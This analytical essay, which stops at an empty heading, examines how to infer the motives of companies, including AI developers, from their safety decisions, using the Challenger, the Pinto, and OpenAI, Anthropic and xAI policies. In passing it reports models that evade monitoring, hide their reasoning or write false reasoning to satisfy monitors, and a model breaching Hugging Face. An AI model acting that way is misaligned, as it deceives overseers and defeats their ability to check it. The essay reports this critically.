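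Anthony Quinton, whom Pettit quotes, thought that talk of a group's beliefs and decisions was metaphorical. He held that saying a group intends something means that all or most of its members do. On this view, Larkfield intended to launch early, since all three executives did, but it had no motive for doing so. Pettit replies that Quinton's account can't describe a group that adopts a position all its members reject, as the workers do when they vote question by question.

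French's critics doubt that the official chart shows how companies really decide. Other critics point out that members can vote tactically. If worker A wants to keep the pay rise and expects the chairperson to go question by question, she can deny that the danger is serious, although she believes it is. The group then officially judges the danger to be minor and the workers keep their money, although two of the three privately think the danger is serious. An AI developer's minutes can be misleading in the same way. A committee may record that a model is low-risk because its members believe it, or because no other finding would have permitted a launch.

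A third view treats a company's motive as shorthand for predicting what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this approach to minds in general with the example of a chess computer, whose moves people predict by asking what a good player would want. "Larkfield fears that rival" would then mean that Larkfield speeds up when the rival gains ground and slows down when the rival falls back, even if nobody at Larkfield feels afraid. List and Pettit also judge whether something is an agent largely by whether treating it as one helps explain and predict its behaviour, so they are closer to this view than to Quinton's.

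The views require different evidence. For French, List and Pettit, an observer can say that Larkfield acts from perceived threat if the company has judged through its own procedures that its rival is a threat and sticks to that judgment, for instance in a launch policy that makes an exception when the rival is close. On Quinton's view, the observer needs to know what most of the people who made the decision were thinking. On the predictive view, a good record of forecasts is enough, but the forecasts may fail once the company replaces its leaders or its rules, and they don't show whom to blame. Prediction is usually enough for a competitor deciding what to do next month. Someone accusing Larkfield of not caring about the public needs more evidence, and courts have their own rules for attributing intent to companies.

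### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people on board died. The evening before, engineers at the booster rocket contractor had advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather. Most people accepted the explanation that NASA's managers had knowingly put the schedule ahead of safety. Congress had underfunded the shuttle, so the programme needed income from carrying commercial satellites, and more flights meant more income. The managers seemed to have overridden the engineers and broken the rules about reporting safety concerns to their superiors.

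The sociologist Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), calls this the "amoral calculator" model. It combines indifference with something close to competitive pressure. She had expected it to be right. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* quotes her as saying that the Challenger launch "appeared to be a typical case of misconduct". But she studied interviews, investigation reports and an archive of more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors, and found that the actions the presidential commission called violations had followed NASA's rules.

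The records pointed to a slower process, which began in 1977. Boosters sometimes came back from flights damaged. Each time, the engineers and managers in charge of them treated the damage as a new danger, found what looked like a local cause, fixed it and, after tests and calculations, classed the remaining risk as acceptable. The next flights usually came back without damage, which seemed to prove them right. When a new fault appeared, they judged it against the faults they had already accepted. This process, which Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance, never required anybody to decide that the schedule mattered more than the crew.

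Pressure still played a large part in her account. Worries about cost and time discouraged the group from halting flights for the long tests that might have explained the damage. She argues that this pressure affected engineers as well as managers, before they consciously weighed anything. Competitive pressure can therefore cause a company to take risks even if it is no one's reason for taking them. An observer who found no executive choosing speed over safety in Larkfield's emails would be wrong to rule out pressure.

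People higher up couldn't easily correct the group. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior reviewers relied on specialists to tell them about each one. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", because an ordinary division of labour hides problems even when nobody is concealing them. It also affected the final discussion, a telephone call among 34 people at three sites. During a break from the call, the contractor's managers reversed their engineers' advice. Nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people there expected NASA to call off the launch. Two investigators later compared temperature with booster damage on all the earlier flights and found a clear connection. The engineers had the same data that night but hadn't combined it.

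Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, replies that Vaughan makes a series of choices look like an accident. NASA chose a booster joint whose engineering had ranked last among four proposals. It flew the shuttle without an escape system for the first minutes of flight, and its top administrators cut safety staff and testing, as Vaughan's own book reports. The night before the launch, the contractor's engineers unanimously opposed it, and four managers overruled them. Nobody warned the astronauts about the booster joints. Allinson argues that obeying the rules does not excuse the managers, because an emergency can be a reason to break them. He had published a rival account of the disaster in 1993, so he had a position to defend.

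The two disagree more about blame than about motive. Managers who failed to see an obvious danger may deserve severe blame even if they never weighed lives against the schedule. Allinson's evidence about the top administrators counts against calling the whole disaster a mistake, since people who cut a safety budget usually know they are giving up some safety to save money. But those administrators did not assess the boosters, so "NASA knowingly traded safety for money" may be true of them and false of the group that kept clearing the boosters to fly.

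One disaster can't show how often companies drift into danger rather than choose it. Vaughan cites a 1989 review by Grabosky of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, only two of which showed careful weighing of costs and benefits. She also cites a study of American electrical equipment makers whose executives admitted they had known their price-fixing was illegal and harmful. Organizations do sometimes calculate, but a claim that a particular one did so needs its own evidence.

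### The Ford Pinto

The Ford Pinto, a small car sold in the 1970s, became the best-known example of such calculation. A rear-end collision could rupture its fuel tank and start a fire. A Ford document that later came to light compared the cost of a design change with a sum of money for the deaths it would prevent. Vaughan mentions that the Pinto case seemed to confirm the amoral calculator model. However, the legal scholar Gary Schwartz had pointed out in 1991 that the document concerned fires after rollovers, covered American vehicles in general, and was meant for the federal safety regulator. It is therefore poor evidence of why Ford chose the Pinto's fuel tank design.

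Dennis Gioia was Ford's recall coordinator in the early 1970s, when the first reports of burning Pintos came in, and he voted against recalling the car. In a 1992 article, *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, he explained how someone who thought of himself as ethical could have done so. He was handling many possible recalls at once and had learned to look for frequent faults with a traceable cause. The early Pinto reports were few and showed no such pattern, so he treated them like any other weak case. He did not remember seeing the decision as a moral one at the time. He also drove a Pinto, which suggests he really thought the risk was small.

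Gioia was explaining his own conduct almost twenty years later, and he had good reason to prefer blaming mental habits over callousness. His account also covers only the recall office, so it can't show what Ford's designers knew from crash tests or what senior executives said about the cost of changing the tank. Different people, who knew different things, made the design decision and the later recall decisions, and they may not have shared a motive that could be called "Ford's motive".

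### Who decides at an AI developer

AI developers could normalise danger in much the same way. Suppose one of Larkfield's models tries to evade its monitoring in one test in 10,000. The engineers find a cause, correct it and class the remaining risk as acceptable. When the next model tries it in one test in 1,000, they compare that rate with the previous model's rather than with zero.

A safety threshold that moves when a model gets near it may be a sign of this. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its preparedness framework, the policy that ties safeguards to dangerous abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. A company might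 rewrite its policy because it has learned from experience or because it is getting used to danger. Checking whether the new version would allow a model that the old one would have stopped can help distinguish the two.

It also matters who has the power to decide. Mark Zuckerberg has long controlled a majority of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares, so his beliefs are more informative about its biggest decisions than a typical chief executive's. Formal power can be misleading, though. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days. Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors, but outsiders rarely learn whether such a body has changed a decision.

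Investors influence how long a company can wait before a release, even though they don't attend meetings about testing. Safety teams attend those meetings, but their influence depends on whether they can hold back a release or only advise against it. If a company employs hundreds of people who are sincerely worried about its products but gives none of them a veto, their sincerity is weak evidence of what the company will do.

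A company's staff also changes. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes a week in February in which one researcher left Anthropic, partly to write poetry, and another left OpenAI over ethical concerns. If 40 of a company's 100 researchers are worried about safety and ten of those 40 resign, the worried share falls from 40% to a third, so the company becomes less cautious on average even though nobody still there has changed their mind.

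### What staff told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November 2026, is the fullest recent account of disagreement inside the leading developers. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased ones could be released safely. Some models had hidden their reasoning, or written a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

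The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. They also debated whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

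These two complaints point to different explanations. Executives who have lost touch may believe the risk is low, and Vaughan's structural secrecy could explain why, since summaries lose detail as they pass through several layers of management. Executives who understand the danger and choose profits anyway are either indifferent or under competitive pressure. Both complaints can't easily be true of the same person, but they could be true of different executives, and the employees' fear was partly about a choice that nobody had made yet.

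OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026) adds that six days earlier OpenAI had announced that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it may hold back even to its own disadvantage, as when it delayed pretraining. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that the Axios report included no response from executives to the specific charge about profits.

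The report is good evidence that serious doubts exist inside both companies. It is much weaker evidence of how common they are, because "many" is imprecise and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. Not all worried employees think badly of their leaders. An Anthropic researcher quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) believed the company "is trying its best", even though it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

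The division between frightened staff and complacent bosses isn't clean either. Infobae reports that Amodei and Pachocki both signed July's employee letter. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly agreed with part of his warning. Fortune quotes Hubinger as writing that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans. "We" could mean his team, most of the staff or the company's leaders, and an observer who quotes the sentence as Anthropic's official belief about risk assumes the widest meaning without evidence.

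### How to attribute a motive

The safest approach is to attribute a motive to the smallest unit that the evidence supports. The Axios report supports the claim that some employees at two companies doubt their strongest models can be released safely, but not the claim that OpenAI knows its models are unsafe and doesn't care. Brockman's diary is evidence about Brockman in 2017. An observer who keeps a log of Larkfield's decisions should add a column for who made each one, and leave it blank when nobody outside the company knows. The smallest unit may still include several people. If a launch needed five people's approval, the executive who wrote the most embarrassing email about it wasn't solely responsible.

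Claims about what a company's procedures reward are usually easier to support than claims about what it wants. Suppose Larkfield pays its product managers a bonus for meeting launch dates, and a tester who wants a delay needs approval from three of them. Larkfield will tend to cut back on testing whoever is in charge, and former employees or leaked policies can confirm how the bonus works. The bonus suggests what Larkfield should change, but it doesn't show why the leaders created it. They may have been indifferent, or they may have copied it from another company without thinking about testing.

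It is hard to infer a company's character from its leader's, or a leader's from the company's. In 2024 Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%, and Axios' *The scariest AI reality* (2025) sets this beside the billions he was spending on his own model, Grok. He may have been insincere, or he may have feared other people's AI enough to want to build his own. An observer couldn't have predicted from his estimate alone how carefully xAI would test its models. A careless release by xAI would also reveal little about Musk unless he had known about the tests. Reputations can also go out of date. In August 2026, OpenAI was publicly slowing down while Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two, was defending its existing safeguards. A leader's beliefs are better evidence when the leader has enough votes to decide alone, but only about the decisions the leader actually makes.

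## Three disputed decisions worked through

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI gave itself permission to lower its safeguards, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, and xAI released a model without a safety report. Critics quickly attributed motives to all three companies. The tests used on Larkfield also apply to these decisions, but they work better on some than on others. Outsiders could see on launch day that xAI's safety report was missing, whereas OpenAI may never use the permission it gave itself.

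### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) sets safeguards according to what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of these areas, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing it. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

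OpenAI added an exception under the heading "Marginal risk". If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", sharing information to support that claim.

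OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's release could raise the danger to everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Suppose 100 people want a model's help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI's strict safeguards would stop 98 of them while looser ones would stop 80. If no other capable model exists, loosening the safeguards lets 18 more people get help. If a rival already offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, all 100 can use that model, and OpenAI's choice makes little difference.

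This argument works for misuse, because an attacker can choose between suppliers. It fails if the danger is that the model itself breaks out or attacks someone, since a rival's unguarded model doesn't make OpenAI's any safer. The clause doesn't separate the two dangers, although if OpenAI judges overall risk honestly, it should reject most adjustments to its safeguards against the second. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is also weaker than it appears. If the rival's safeguards stop 40 attackers in 100, OpenAI's must stop at least 41, but if the rival's drop to 10, OpenAI's need to stop only 11.

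Critics noticed the clause within a day or so of publication. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, as saying, "What really governs their decisions is competitive pressure—not safety." Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. In the same article, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, commented on another change, OpenAI's decision to stop testing models for their power to persuade people. He wondered whether the company was simply chasing revenue with minimal regard for society. So one expert inferred competitive pressure from the document, and another inferred something close to indifference.

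Goldman and Kahn also report that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause itself is narrower, allowing weaker safeguards only where the overall risk barely changes. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a reviewer who is generally scathing about OpenAI calls the section good, because a public promise to stay safer than the rival is better than no promise, and because the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. The reviewer doesn't trust OpenAI to keep the promise.

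On the least charitable view, OpenAI wrote the clause as an excuse to use when safeguards became expensive. If it acted from competitive pressure, it wanted to avoid losing customers to a company with fewer restrictions. OpenAI may also have sincerely believed that the extra risk would be small, which is roughly what it claims. Perceived threat fits less well because the clause applies to any developer, however benign. However, a company that feared a particular rival would probably not name it in a published policy. Disorganisation fits worst because someone drafted the conditions carefully.

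Applying the tests to a permission reveals very little until the company uses it, and OpenAI does not appear to have used this one. The permission's conditions require a public acknowledgement, so the absence of one is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hasn't openly lowered its safeguards on these grounds. But under the same framework, when OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI doesn't have to announce any resulting adjustment, so rivals' releases could have affected its standards without anyone outside noticing.

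xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025, without any published safety tests, came close to being a trial of the clause. Eight days later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, and applied the safeguards for that level. A company looking for an excuse might have pointed to xAI. This is only weak evidence of restraint, because OpenAI could not have confirmed how dangerous Grok 4 was or how well xAI had protected it, and it may rarely be able to confirm such things. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI says it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. If so, the clause may be almost unusable, and an observer can infer little about OpenAI's restraint from its disuse.

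Events in 2026 allow a better test, though of the company rather than the clause. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for training and tests that involve tools, starting with models as capable as its Sol model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. A developer that had underestimated the risk would respond this way to the evidence, but an indifferent company might have done the same to protect itself.

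In the same August announcement, OpenAI promised to develop the framework further but did not mention the clause. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* rated a model as Critical for the first time. It still referred readers to the April 2025 framework, which OpenAI had expected to update before any model reached that level. On 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by the end of November, so the clause's future remains open. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European law, bars the release of a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. Its rules for accepting risk make no exception for rivals' releases, but OpenAI continues to use the April 2025 framework alongside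 it.

The clause should therefore hardly change anyone's view of why OpenAI takes risks. An observer can be confident only that in April 2025 the company foresaw circumstances in which a competitor's conduct would affect its own safeguards. A rewritten framework that kept the permission but dropped the public acknowledgement would be much more revealing, since acknowledging an adjustment would not slow the company down. If OpenAI ever uses the clause, observers should look at which safeguards it relaxes. Relaxing only those that drive away customers would point to competitive pressure. It would also help to know who at OpenAI checks the rival's safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes.

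### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the earlier policy as a binary trigger under which the company would stop training if AI reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Version 3.0 replaced this with more flexible responses. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause.

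Anthropic defends the change as better for safety. In its policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast the technology advanced, and more responsible ones could no longer study how to make it safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy's argument is based on perceived threat, because it concerns the harm less careful developers would do if they led. Kaplan's remark fits either that motive or a fear of losing business equally well.

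*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, distinguishes changes in Anthropic's promises from changes in its practices. The company dropped the pause commitment and turned some demanding protections into industry-wide recommendations, including Security Level 4, the think tank RAND's standard for guarding model weights. But it did not lower any precaution it was already taking. It also added a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which assess its overall risk in more depth than system cards do. GovAI's first reaction was nevertheless rather negative.

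People also disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone at the company, points out that earlier versions of the policy always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Readers discussing that post on LessWrong argued over an older essay on such commitments, which included a promise to delay development "if needed". One thought it would be odd to read that as "unless other groups are not also delaying". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

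If the warning was there all along, the change in February is weaker evidence that Anthropic's aims had shifted. But the original promise was then also a weaker signal of concern than many people thought, because Anthropic had not really bound itself. Mowshowitz adds that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the new version and thinks the specific commitments were a mistake, was not at Anthropic when it made them. A company can reverse a promise because different people now make the decision, even if nobody's motives have changed.

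A developer's motive is especially hard to infer when it makes pausing conditional on its lead. If it stops training for two months with a four-month lead, it will still be ahead when it resumes, but with a one-month lead it will be a month behind. A company that fears for its revenue will pause in the first case and refuse in the second, and so will a company that fears what the runner-up would do with the technology. As in Larkfield's equation, both motives weaken together when the lead is long enough that precaution has little effect on the developer's rank.

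An indifferent company could also readily accept such a rule, since Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead. That judgment depends partly on how it views its competitors, and Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has an incentive to view them unfavorably.

An observer can separate competitive pressure from perceived threat only in situations where the rival that could take Anthropic's customers is not the rival Anthropic fears, or where a pause affects sales and research differently.

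| Situation | If the motive is competitive pressure | If the motive is perceived threat |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted competitor is one month behind and the feared rival is a year behind | Refuses a three-month pause | Accepts it |
| The feared rival is one month behind but sells little, and the main commercial competitors are a year behind | Accepts a three-month pause | Refuses it |
| The company could keep a finished model off the market while using it for research | Reluctant, because it loses sales | Willing, because it keeps its technical lead |
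| The company could delay training while selling its existing models | Fairly willing in the short run | Reluctant, because the feared rival catches up |

Anthropic held back Mythos in the first half of 2026 and postponed pretraining in November. Together, these decisions don't favour either explanation, and a company that cared enough about the risk could have made both. The November delay counts against the idea that Anthropic rewrote its policy to avoid ever having to pause, because it delayed without waiting for its competitors and while Amodei thought the leaders were only months apart.

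The test of cheap precautions also gives modest evidence against indifference. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and took on extra reporting, which uses staff time but need not slow its models. However, a company worried only about its reputation might do the same to soften the news of a broken promise. According to GovAI, Anthropic undertakes to match competitors' precautions if they are more effective and it can adopt them "at similar cost", which suggests that cost is a consideration. The phrase fits competitive pressure slightly better than perceived threat, because a company worried mainly about a dangerous rival might pay considerably more for a safeguard that didn't slow it down. But companies rarely commit to unlimited spending in a policy, whatever their motive.

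The Future of Life Institute found that three of Anthropic's main competitors have also retreated from pledges to pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had listed conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies shared in 2025. The competitors' retreat makes a cause specific to Anthropic less likely, though the common cause could be fear of rivals, commercial pressure or a discovery that the original pledges were unworkable.

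Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said he had never put any faith in Anthropic's policy and asked people to remember that he was right to call it empty. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's essay asked where Yudkowsky had said so beforehand. The request was sensible because a prediction recorded before the event is much better evidence of a critic's judgment than a later claim to have made one.

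The record makes indifference somewhat less likely than it first seemed, and barely changes the balance between competitive pressure and perceived threat. Internal records showing how Anthropic measures its lead would help most. Competitive pressure becomes more likely if Anthropic compares released products and revenue, and perceived threat does if it compares unreleased models and focuses on one or two developers. If Anthropic kept training while it had a clear lead and its own Risk Report described a serious danger, that would be strong evidence against both explanations and would make indifference more likely again.

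### xAI's release of Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and presented it as the most intelligent model in the world. It published no system card or other account of safety testing. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless", and Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called the way xAI had handled safety "completely irresponsible". The day before the launch, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler".

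The company does not appear to have explained why there was no report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. On 20 August, six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card (its name for a system card). It covered how readily the model helped with harmful requests, how often it was dishonest, and how much it knew that could be useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. On the same day, xAI published the finished version of its risk management framework, which it had promised for May.

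How much a report would have slowed xAI down depends on whether it had finished its tests. If it had, as Hendrycks's statement suggests, a few people could have written up the results in perhaps a few days, and xAI could have launched on 9 July and published them the following week. If the tests were incomplete, xAI would have had to postpone the launch to produce a proper report. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so if xAI had held Grok 4 until its August model card was ready, it would have launched 13 days after GPT-5 instead of 29 days before it.

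Competitive pressure could explain a launch before the tests were complete, but it is a much poorer explanation for keeping completed results private for six weeks. The card's publication date doesn't show when xAI ran the tests, so it can't settle which of these happened. A developer can also have reasons other than avoiding delay to withhold a report, for instance if the results are embarrassing or would show users how to misuse the model.

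The other explanations are just as uncertain. xAI's leaders may not have cared what the tests showed, or they may have thought this model was too limited to be dangerous, though Musk has long warned about AI in general. They may have feared OpenAI or Google enough to hurry the launch, but withholding a report for another six weeks would not have helped stop either company from winning. Or xAI, which was only two years old and growing very fast, may not have assigned anyone to publish a report by a fixed date. The missed deadline for its framework fits both that explanation and a general lack of interest in such documents.

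xAI's competitors had mixed records. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. They also quote Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology on an "emerging pattern" of developers launching models well before the promised documentation or without any. Yet OpenAI published a system card with its o3 model in April, and Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May. Developers competing with xAI could therefore publish on time, and xAI's delay was at the worse end of a range that included Google's. xAI could not use OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1, because it was advertising Grok 4 as the best model available.

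The most useful comparison is with xAI's own later conduct. It published model cards for Grok 4 Fast in September 2025 and for Grok 4.1 in November, on or close to the day of each launch. Competition had not eased, so publishing a report evidently didn't have to delay a launch much. This makes competitive pressure a less convincing explanation for the missing report in July. An indifferent company might have changed its practice after criticism made silence embarrassing, and a disorganised one might have had a template by then. From January 2026, California's SB 53 required large developers to publish such reports, so cards published after that are weaker evidence of xAI's motives. The improvement also didn't extend to everything, as xAI left the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey unanswered.

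xAI's response to the antisemitic posts is less useful. It apologised within days and blamed a change to Grok's instructions, but it had not postponed Grok 4. The posts were on public view and damaging to the company, so correcting them quickly was in its own interest.

Marks and Barak both worked for competitors, which could benefit if customers or regulators came to distrust xAI. That is a reason to discount the word "reckless", but not the complaint that there was no report, which anyone could check. Suppose a neutral expert would use such a word for 60% of serious lapses and 10% of minor ones, while a competitor's employee would use it for 60% and 30%. Hearing it from the neutral expert would multiply the odds that a lapse was serious by six, while hearing it from the competitor's employee would only double them.

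The discount should probably be smaller here. Barak said he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor, and Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases. People campaigning for their employer usually leave out such admissions. But Barak and Marks were complaining about the same omission, and neither could tell why xAI had made it.

Using the invented likelihoods from the example of Larkfield's missing system card, the omission triples the odds of indifference relative to pressure, and does the same for disorganisation. It doesn't change the odds between indifference and disorganisation. An observer who thinks xAI had not finished its tests might double the likelihood of the omission under pressure, which would reduce the threefold increase to 1.5.

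Competition alone probably does not explain six weeks without a report, but confidence in any particular alternative should be low. Dated test records would help a great deal. If the tests were complete in June and a senior executive blocked publication, indifference or a wish to hide the results would become more likely. If the testers had asked for more time and the company had launched anyway to beat GPT-5, competitive pressure would become almost as plausible an explanation as it first seemed.

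### Comparing the three

| | OpenAI's clause | Anthropic's policy 3.0 | xAI's Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company did | Allowed itself to lower safeguards in future | Withdrew a promise but kept its existing precautions | Released a model six weeks before its safety report |
| Most useful evidence | It doesn't appear to have used the clause | Added reporting, and a later pause it had not promised | Prompt reports for later models under similar competition |
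| Where the judgement moved | Hardly at all | Somewhat away from indifference | Away from competitive pressure as the whole explanation |
| What remains unresolved | Almost everything about motive | Pressure or perceived threat | Indifference, low risk belief or disorganisation |
| Evidence that would help most | The rewritten clause, or a case of its use | How Anthropic measures its lead, and over whom | When the tests ended and who decided not to publish |

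The tests were most informative about motive in xAI's case because the missing precaution was easy to take, and xAI took it a few months later in much the same circumstances. They were less informative for OpenAI and Anthropic, which changed written policies, because companies with quite different motives can have good reasons to write the same policy. They were slightly more informative for Anthropic than for OpenAI because Anthropic had since acted in ways that its new policy did not require.

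How much a decision reveals about motive has little to do with how much it matters. A promise to pause could one day keep a catastrophic model from being trained, while a late report on Grok 4 may have harmed nobody. xAI's decision was the easiest of the three to interpret, but that doesn't make it the worst. Readers also have to interpret the evidence the same way for every company. Anyone who takes the missing Grok 4 report as a sign that something other than competition influenced xAI should draw a similar, if weaker, conclusion from Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's decision not to publish one for GPT-4.1.

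## Choosing a response when the motive is uncertain

Inspectors of factories, mines and nursing homes often have to act before they know why a company broke a rule. In *The "Criminology of the Corporation" and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies* (1984), Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three views of violators that guide regulators. An amoral calculator breaks the law whenever doing so is profitable. Vaughan later used this label for the common view of NASA. A political citizen breaks a rule on principle because it thinks the rule is unreasonable. An incompetent organisation means to comply but is badly run.

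Inspectors who see a company as a calculator act like police officers and punish it. Those who see a political citizen explain the rule, bargain and sometimes adjust it, and those who see incompetence give advice, as a consultant would. Each style fails when inspectors misjudge the company. If they punish a company that objects in good faith, it may do only what the law strictly requires. A calculator will use bargaining to gain time, and may learn from friendly advice what the inspectors overlook. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, call enforcement that responds to a company's reasons for not complying "target-analytic".

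The categories of calculator, political citizen and incompetent organisation fit AI developers imperfectly. A disorganised developer fits the incompetent category, and one that thinks the risk is low, or fears a particular rival more than the risk, resembles a political citizen. But a calculator could be either indifferent or under competitive pressure. A fine that would change an indifferent developer's behaviour may have little effect on one that expects to lose its market if it slows down alone.

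### Escalating on conduct

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposed a way for regulators to act without first settling a company's motive. The regulator starts by cooperating, punishes a company that exploits this, and forgives it once it complies. Game theorists call this strategy tit for tat. Scholz had derived it for companies that care only about money and deal with the regulator repeatedly. Braithwaite came to recommend the same strategy through fieldwork in industries such as coal mining and nursing homes, where he saw managers agree to expensive improvements although they faced almost no legal risk. Punishing such managers insults them and wastes money on litigation, but trusting every company invites abuse.

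Ayres and Braithwaite arrange the regulator's options in a pyramid. Most cases end at the bottom, with persuasion. The steps above it are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and its permanent loss. The intermediate steps are important because a regulator that can only close a company down cannot credibly threaten it over a minor offence. For example, an AI regulator that could only ban models could not credibly threaten a company over a late system card. The penalties also have to grow with delay, or it will be cheaper for a company to keep negotiating than to comply.

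The company's response then helps reveal its motive. Suppose a regulator asks Larkfield for the system card it left out in March. If Larkfield was disorganised, it may publish the card within days and forget the next one. If its leaders think the model is harmless, they will argue, but good evidence may persuade them. If they are under competitive pressure, they will want to know whether rivals have received the same request. If they are indifferent, they will probably wait for a warning letter before doing anything.

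The evidence that escalation works is mixed. An Australian study of 96 regulatory agencies found a group that almost never used its enormous powers, as the pyramid predicts, but it could not measure whether those agencies achieved more than others. Braithwaite, in *responsive regulation*, lists later research supporting the strategy, including a 2016 review of what deters corporate crime, though he is defending his own theory. *Responsive Regulation (5)* (2020) objects that escalation assumes companies and regulators both respond rationally and predictably, and that political pressure, rather than the company's conduct, may determine what the regulator does.

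A more serious objection for AI is that escalation may be too slow. Tit for tat needs a second round, which a single catastrophe could prevent. Suppose each step of the pyramid takes three months, and a developer's dangerous practice carries a 1% chance of catastrophe per quarter. If an indifferent developer stops only when the regulator suspends its licence a year later, the total chance of catastrophe over that year is about 4%. If the practice involves a model used only inside the company, the regulator may not start escalating until months after the practice began.

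Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion can fail as a first step when the regulator will meet a profit-seeking company only once, or when a company is too irrational to respond to incentives. For irrational companies, they recommend sanctions that remove the ability to do harm, such as revoking a licence. The same reasoning suggests choosing the first step by the size of the possible harm. A regulator can escalate gradually over late documents. Where a failure could kill thousands of people, it can require proof of safeguards before training or release, whatever it believes about the developer's motives. This requirement will sometimes delay careful developers unnecessarily, and somebody has to decide which dangers justify it.

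### A worked decision

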